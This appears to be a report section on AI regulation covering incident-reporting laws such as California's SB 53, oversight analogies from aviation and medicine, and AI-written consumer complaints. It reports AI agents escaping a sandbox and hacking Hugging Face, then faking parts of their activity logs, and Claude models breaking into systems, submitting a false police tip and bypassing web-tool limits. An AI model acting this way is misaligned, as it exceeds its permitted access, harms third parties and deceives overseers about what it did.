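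Public bodies can qualify for this status. The Act's preamble mentions police units that look for terrorist content, alongside charities and hotlines for child abuse images. A police unit with this status is still making referrals rather than giving orders, so a platform does not break the law by refusing one. The concern is that a busy platform may treat referrals as orders.

Priority seems to matter, since digiQ's reports through channels for experts succeeded far more often than HateAid's ordinary reports. The two groups reported different posts, so the channel may explain only part of the gap. Epp would welcome priority for a charity that supports victims, but the state gets the same advantage when the flagger is a police unit.

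### Government demands about AI outputs

In January 2026, after users of X had made sexualised pictures of women with Grok, India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content that the chatbot had generated and gave it 72 hours to report back, including on its technical safeguards and what it had done about the users responsible. Financial Express' *X admits lapse* (2026) covered the order. A woman who sends a removal notice for one picture can't demand any of this, so the order could help people who never complained. A ministry could use the same kind of order against a chatbot's answers about politicians.

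Meta's *India* reports that in the second half of 2025 the company restricted over 22,000 AI-made posts about politicians in India, under court orders that local police had submitted. These made up more than half of everything it restricted in the country on Facebook and Instagram. Some may have been deceptive fakes and others satire, but the total doesn't separate them.

Official pressure over a chatbot's private answers would be harder to detect, because there is no post whose author could be notified. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic counted 22 in the second half of 2025, excluding requests to preserve data. Those figures don't cover demands to change what a chatbot tells people. If a ministry persuaded a developer to block a name, the public might learn less about it than Gupta learned about the inspectors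 who reported his posts.

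## Who benefits when AI developers must report incidents

Since 2024, the EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. The company gets little in return, and the person harmed usually gets nothing. Supporters can reply that the laws are meant to prevent future accidents, not to benefit either party.

### The case for reporting as a way to learn

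In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and it hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. American officials then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects such accounts from the whole industry.

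Passengers whose flights land safely gain the most from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and they never find out which report protected them. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the reporting pilot benefits or whether anyone wins a claim.

The argument for mandatory reporting is strongest for near misses, because they are common and nobody has a claim to bring. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. A system that records only deaths and injuries would miss most of the warnings.

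AI companies have already learned from each other's incidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The public and the three organisations benefited, although no law had required OpenAI to publish anything.

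### The bargain in aviation

The ASRS encourages pilots to report candidly by limiting the penalties they face. A pilot sends her report to NASA, which has no power to punish her. NASA removes the details that identify her, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish her, agrees not to use the report against her except in cases such as accidents and crimes. If she broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

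American railways copied the system, with NASA running theirs too, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Close cooperation between developers and officials could also lead to regulatory capture. Pilots have their own safety at stake when they fly, which gives them a reason to report that most AI engineers lack.

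### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicines and dams. They describe seven design choices: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident counts, how close to harm it must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's name, and what happens after a report is made. Most of the other choices depend on whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone responsible.

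| Design choice | To learn from incidents | To hold companies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Often an agency that can't punish anyone | A regulator |
| What counts | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
| Compulsory? | Usually voluntary | Usually compulsory |
| Who knows the reporter's name | Few people or nobody | The regulator, if the reporter is a company |
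| What happens next | The agency shares the lessons | The regulator can audit or penalise the company |

Few systems pursue both goals, because staff who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest that a country may need two systems.

Compulsory reporting can protect people who never file a report or complaint themselves. A study by Kesari found that American state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful. But some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that required companies to report these cases too, complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent.

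### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for some of the New York details in the table. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 73 |
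|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incidents" | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment |
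| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state office | The authority in the country where the incident happened |
| Who enforces the duty | The attorney general | The attorney general | National authorities |
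| Must anyone tell the person harmed? | No | No | No |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three require published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois is the first state to also require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

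Only the EU's list clearly includes discrimination. Once the high-risk rules apply, if the vendor of the tool that marked down the 58-year-old bookkeeper found that it broke age discrimination law, it would have to tell a national authority, but nobody would have to tell her. A vendor that never tests its tool for age bias would also have nothing to report, so the effect of the reporting duty depends on how well vendors are required to test.

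China has required incident reports since 2023. AI services there must give users a way to report problems and must report "illegal content" to the government. The government benefits a good deal from the second requirement because it censors speech.

### California's definition and its first test

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
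2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

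The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of the definition. OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions over several days in July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the exclusion for tests. But that exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking, not their honesty. A simpler explanation is that nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. In late August, after Snow spoke, the evaluator METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer for the state could argue that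 this was deceiving the developer and so fell under the fourth category, but she would still have to show that it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

#### What the public can send and see

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The form asks for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Under the law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

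Even a well-informed victim would struggle to fill in the form. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until days later. Before then, Hugging Face could not have named the developer or said whether the model was in internal use.

The public can't read developers' incident reports because the law exempts them from California's public records act, though officials may pass them to legislators, the governor or other agencies. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of a security flaw can help attackers. But there are only a few frontier developers, so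 a summary that hides their identities may not reveal much.

#### Reports and enforcement so far

The office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, and nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She added that no company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed, so companies might be fully complying even if they have filed no reports. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

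The best-documented allegation under SB 53 concerns large developers' duty to publish a safety framework and follow it, rather than their duty to report incidents. OpenAI's framework commits it to placing each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for three releases between June and September. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It did assess the models under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

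### Whether the rules favour incumbents

SB 53 gives little reason for the common worry that the fixed costs of regulation will overwhelm small companies. Its duty to report incidents applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few can afford, and its fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A small start-up that builds on someone else's model does not have to report incidents to the state.

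The burden on large developers is light, though. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the law "codifies" safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily, to create "a level playing field" (California Senate). A developer that already tests its models carefully gains if the law makes a less careful rival do the same.

Developers also benefited while legislators were writing SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 to overcome opposition, according to analyses by the California Assembly and the California Legislature.

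| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The higher revenue threshold mainly spares medium-sized developers, but the lower penalty helps the biggest companies a great deal. The maximum fine for a company with $500 million in annual revenue fell from 2 per cent of that revenue to 0.2 per cent, and it is an even smaller share for larger companies.

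In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to cover models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition would have covered OpenAI's own incident, but it is narrow, and a company that proposes a definition early may head off a broader one.

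The same small group of experts often advises both the government and AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. People harmed by AI have no comparable presence, although these ties don't show bias and the state needs people who understand the technology.

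The history of SB 53 supports Galanter's view that repeat players do best when they can influence the rules in advance. Edelman's theory fits the safety frameworks, because each company writes the standard that officials will use to judge it. But incumbents don't always win, as Illinois has since enacted the independent audits that California dropped.

### Medical devices and self-driving cars

Older reporting duties show what companies do once a law is settled. American medical device makers must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. By an estimate Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers submit 90 per cent of the reports in the agency's main database, so the FDA would know far less without this requirement.

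*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) compares when the manufacturer learned of each event with when the FDA received the report, using more than 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022.

| When the FDA received the report | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
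| Unclear, because the dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

Three manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports. The delays hurt doctors and patients who used a faulty device in the meantime. The true delays may be longer, because the manufacturer itself records when it learned of an event. SB 53's 15-day reporting period also starts when the developer discovers the incident.

The rules for cars show how a reporting duty can shrink. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, as well as those involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which still need an attentive driver. Tesla reported the most crashes, and Reuters' *Trump transition recommends scrapping car-crash reporting requirement opposed by Tesla* (2024) found that its cars accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes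 reported by mid-October 2024.

In 2025 NHTSA kept the order but loosened it. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if its only notable result was that a vehicle needed towing. Tesla probably gained most, because it had by far the most driver-assistance reports and companies that run driverless taxis must still report crashes of that kind. Tesla had a fair complaint that the old rule made it look worse than other carmakers, because its cars send it crash data automatically and it learned of the kinds of crashes that others never heard about. Raising the standard for other carmakers would also have addressed that complaint, and would have left researchers and car buyers with more information.

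Reporting requirements work better when someone outside the company can check the facts. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left out the dragging in its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but officials learned of it, partly because the car had recorded video. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The money went to the government, and the woman had to reach her own settlement with the company. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's systems, there may be no witness, police officer or injured person to contradict the developer's account.

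### Public incident databases

Several public databases collect AI incident reports that no law requires. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from anyone, and editors filter them. Most of its top contributors come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim, so it depends less on companies than the official systems do. It can also include cases that SB 53 does not cover, such as those of a wrongly rejected tenant or a person depicted in a fake nude.

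But outsiders rarely know what went wrong inside a system, so the entries often lack the details an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. The databases also tend to miss harms that no one has noticed. The OECD's monitor, for example, finds incidents by searching news reports. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, covers the break-ins that Anthropic found in its review. The monitor would have had no news to find if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

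Companies probably hold many more complaints than public authorities do. In a European Commission survey of consumers who had a problem with a product, 81 per cent told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a public authority. People harmed by a chatbot are likewise likely to complain to the company that runs it. None of the three state laws requires developers to publish these complaints.

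### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an internal exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a real unsolved murder.

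Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months after its AI sent it to Philadelphia police, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to detectives.

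Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

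None of the four laws would have required Anthropic to report the false tip.

- **California.** Nobody died or was injured, and Claude didn't deceive Anthropic. If the tip had counted, the 15 days would have begun when Anthropic found it, not on July 18, and the report would have gone to an office in California instead of the Philadelphia police.
- **New York and Illinois.** Neither law was in force. New York's 72 hours would have been quicker than California's 15 days once Anthropic knew, but a shorter deadline doesn't help a company notice something. The audits in Illinois might, if auditors ask how a developer checks what its models have done.
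- **The EU.** Claude was doing an internal exercise in the United States, not working as a high-risk system in Europe. The AI Act separately requires makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but a tip in a spam folder is not serious in the Act's sense.

OpenAI's proposed amendment would not have covered the tip either, because Claude used a public form and took no confidential information. It might have covered some of the other cases, such as the one involving commands on a server.

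Disclosing voluntarily let Anthropic choose the timing, describe the cases in its own words and present itself as open. It also brought bad headlines, which a developer with similar incidents would have avoided by not reporting them. KQED noted in July that other companies' silence didn't mean their models hadn't misbehaved. A broader legal duty to report would therefore help honest companies as well as the public.

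The laws would offer an individual little even if the same incident had done more harm. Suppose Claude's tip had named a real man, the spam filter had missed it, and detectives had held him for two days. An arrest is neither a death nor a bodily injury, so California would still not have required a report. Even if it had, the state would have kept the report confidential and, at most, counted his case in a yearly summary. To sue anyone, he would first have to learn that an AI model had sent the tip, and only Anthropic or the police could tell him.

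## Whether AI-written complaints help individuals

People who know which company harmed them often don't complain because it takes too much work. Suppose a fitness app keeps a woman's location data after she asks for its deletion, and getting the data deleted would be worth €80 to her. She would need four hours to find the rule, two to write the complaint, and two more to chase the authority over the following year. If she values her time at €15 an hour, those eight hours are worth €120, so she gives up. A chatbot that finds the rule, drafts the complaint and writes the reminders might cut her work to one hour, worth €15, which would make complaining worthwhile.

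Repeat players spread the same costs over many cases, one of the nine advantages Galanter lists. AI could therefore close part of the gap between them and individuals, even if individuals have no more money than before. A chatbot may also help someone realise she has a claim, if she describes a problem and learns that the law forbids it. But she has to notice something first, and the bookkeeper with 40 identical rejection emails has little to describe.

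### Complaints to an American financial regulator

The best evidence comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees banks, lenders and the companies that keep people's credit records. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which decides whether to offer relief, such as a refund or a corrected record. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that the CFPB published between March 2015 and March 2024.

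Shin and colleagues ran each complaint through commercial software, identified in an earlier draft as Winston AI, that estimates the probability that AI wrote a text. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored at least 99 per cent. A second detector agreed with Winston AI 94.1 per cent of the time. Almost no complaints from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reached the 99 per cent threshold, so false alarms were rare. By March 2024, 9.8 per cent of complaints reached it.

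The researchers then compared these complaints with those scoring 5 per cent or less, using only complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. Companies gave relief in 49.3 per cent of the AI-written complaints and 39.9 per cent of the others.

That 9.4-point gap doesn't show that AI caused the extra relief, because people who use chatbots may have different problems or be more persistent. To allow for this, Shin and colleagues looked at how many households in each complainant's postal area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home, both measured before ChatGPT existed. Both predicted who would use AI. Assuming they affected relief only through AI use, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The results also suggest that, without AI, its users would have done worse than non-users with similar complaints from similar areas.

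The assumption is plausible but hard to prove. In 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, neither fact about the area predicted relief, which supports the assumption. However, that test would not detect other changes in those areas after 2022, such as a credit-repair firm (a business that charges people to dispute items on their credit records) starting to advertise there.

Shin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people imagined handling complaints and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to offer money. Some complaints were originals and others had been edited by ChatGPT without changing the facts. The edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher, both among ordinary participants and among people who had worked in finance. In a third experiment, with new complaints and versions of equal length, the difference was 0.17. So better writing alone can sway a reader, at least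 when the reader isn't spending a company's money. This supports Galanter's view that skill in presenting a claim matters apart from its merits.

The study cannot measure how many people complained only because a chatbot made it easy, or distinguish consumers using chatbots from credit-repair firms using them. It also ends in early 2024, when companies probably weren't looking for AI-written text. Part of the benefit may have come from sounding better than other complainants, and that part would shrink as other complainants started using the same tools.

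### More complaints than officials can read

Since then, complaints have risen sharply.

| Authority | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB, United States | 3.2 million complaints | 6.6 million complaints |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 11,091 new cases | 16,160 new cases |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, EU | 555 complaints | 2,725 complaints |

The American figures come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and the last row comes from Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The supervisor, which mainly checks how EU institutions use personal data, linked the rise to AI and other automated tools. Officials rejected most of the complaints as inadmissible. Many were about companies and national authorities, so some people had presumably sent polished complaints to the wrong office.

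None of the three has measured how much of the growth is due to AI. The CFPB also blames credit-repair firms and social media posts that encourage people to file, according to Orrick (2026). Ireland's privacy authority says only that many of its extra complaints involved AI. Some of the growth comes from people who had real claims and would once have given up.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is receiving cases faster than its staff can conclude them. In 2025 it received 45 per cent more cases than in 2024 but concluded 12 per cent more, and about 6,700 of the year's new cases were still open when it ended. The Commission reports longer waits, and warns that chatbots often produce inaccurate or invalid requests that make it harder for people to use their rights. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that it was heading for more than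 20,000 cases in 2026. Some people had pasted their instructions to the chatbot into the complaint form. The commissioners advised people to "submit something short and to the point".

British public bodies describe the same problem. A caseworker for one Labour MP told the Guardian that half the emails to the office are now AI-written in some form (summarised in Kommersant, 2026). Researchers call the effect on public bodies "agentic flooding". TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (2026) reports that councils and courts face growing backlogs with no extra budget, and that chatbots sometimes cite irrelevant or nonexistent sources, which someone then has to check. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales noticed more complaints about social services that AI had probably written.

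Companies make a similar case. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026) accepts that chatbots help consumers express legitimate concerns, but says they also produce long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence. He has an interest in the matter, because he runs a financial firm and was welcoming reforms to the ombudsman that hears complaints against such firms, but his point about evidence matches the Irish authority's experience.

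### Who gains from a longer queue

Suppose an office can decide 10,000 complaints a year, receives 10,000 and decides them all. Of these, 2,000 concern serious harm (such as a lost job), 6,000 are ordinary, and 2,000 are easy to close, mostly because the office has no power over the matter.

Chatbots then become common, and the office, with the same staff, receives 25,000 complaints. Of these, 3,000 are serious, including 1,000 from people who would once have given up. Another 10,000 are ordinary and 12,000 are easy to close. For simplicity, the example assumes that every complaint takes the same time. The table shows how many of each kind the office decides that year, depending on which it takes first.

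| Order of work | Serious | Ordinary | Easy to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots: all 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| In order of arrival | 1,200 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Most serious first | 3,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Easiest first | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

If the office handles complaints in order of arrival, fewer people with serious claims get a decision than before, even though more have come forward. Someone who files on the last day of the year has 15,000 complaints ahead of her and waits eighteen months. If the office receives 25,000 complaints again the following year, the wait grows to three years. The company she complained about benefits most, because it can carry on as before while she waits.

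**If the office takes the most serious complaints first**, everyone with a serious claim gets a decision, including the 1,000 newcomers. This is the best result for the people harmed, but it relies on officers recognising serious complaints, and chatbots can make minor ones look serious. If 9,000 of the ordinary complaints look as serious as the 3,000 that are, the office has 12,000 apparently urgent cases and time for 10,000. It would then reach about 2,500 of the 3,000 serious ones.

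**If the office takes the easiest first**, it can report 10,000 closed complaints, as many as before, without deciding any of the serious or ordinary ones. In practice, easy complaints would take less time, so the office would get further down the list, but the hardest cases would still come last. This would benefit companies with the most complicated misconduct and people who only needed to be told that they had written to the wrong place.

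Ireland's privacy authority says it concentrates its resources on cases with greater risk to individuals, which favours serious complaints. It also has a fast-track unit, to which it may send cases where the company has answered fully and properly explained anything it withheld. This saves everyone time, but a company with a good privacy office will get onto the fast track more easily than a small firm.

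The CFPB avoids most of the queue because it doesn't decide complaints itself. In 2025, 97 per cent of the complaints it sent to companies went out within a day, although WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes a shrinking workforce. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, in 37 per cent of the complaints they received. That is about 2.2 million, more than all the complaints the bureau received in 2023. Nobody has checked how many involved real errors, and fewer than 1 per cent of complaints brought the consumer any money. A system that sends complaints to companies can handle far more of them than one in which an official has to read each one, but it leaves each company to judge the complaints against itself.

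### Automated replies and filters

Companies also benefit when text is easy to produce. The three big American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, have sent some near-identical replies to more than 1,000 consumers each, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). By mid-2025 their replies took over 50 days on average, close to the 60-day limit. The bureaus also use software that rejects batches of complaints with phrases in common, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). This is a reasonable defence against credit-repair firms that send the same letter thousands of times. But strangers who ask the same chatbot for help may also get similar sentences, and the software could treat their complaints as coming from one firm.

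Other filters are harder to check. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one credit bureau accounted for more than 90 per cent of them. Either that bureau receives most of the fraudulent complaints or it suspects fraud more readily than other companies do. Shin and colleagues warn that if companies start to discount AI-written complaints, this will mostly hurt the people who needed help writing them. Companies can also automate their own claims, as copyright owners have done with removal notices.

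### What AI can't supply

A chatbot can explain the law, draft a complaint and help a tired person persist through a third reminder, but it can't provide many of the other advantages that repeat players have.

A well-written complaint can still lack evidence that the company holds. About nine in ten people who complain to the CFPB about a credit bureau say they have already disputed the error with it. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed the earlier dispute in only about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent. Some consumers may be wrong or untruthful, but the bureaus keep the dispute records, so better wording won't settle who is right. Likewise, a chatbot could write the bookkeeper an excellent complaint about her hiring score without being able to find out what the score was.

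A chatbot can't give her a reputation either. Galanter's lobbyist could threaten to come back, but a company knows that most individuals won't, however formidable their letters sound. As such letters become common, they also become weaker evidence of the sender's determination. An organisation that brings cases year after year could get more from the same tools, for example by sorting thousands of complaints to find the ten best test cases.

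Influence over the complaint rules may matter most. In February 2026 the CFPB added notices to its complaint website telling people not to use it to report errors on credit records, and began requiring them to attest that their complaints were true. The three credit bureaus and their trade groups influenced the changes, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. The law firm Cooley found in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* that the new notice largely follows wording a trade group suggested. In June the CFPB told consumers to exhaust their dispute rights with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency.

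The CFPB says it is correcting flaws that had long made the system less useful to consumers, and abuse by credit-repair firms is a real problem. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the notices appear before people can complain about anything, including mortgages and debt collection. Shin and colleagues had recommended building a writing assistant into the complaint form and checking whether companies treat similar facts alike, which is almost the opposite approach.

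Shin and colleagues identified AI-written complaints using the consumers' accounts that the CFPB publishes. In August 2026 the bureau said it would stop publishing these accounts because they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*), so nobody outside the bureau will be able to repeat the study on new complaints.
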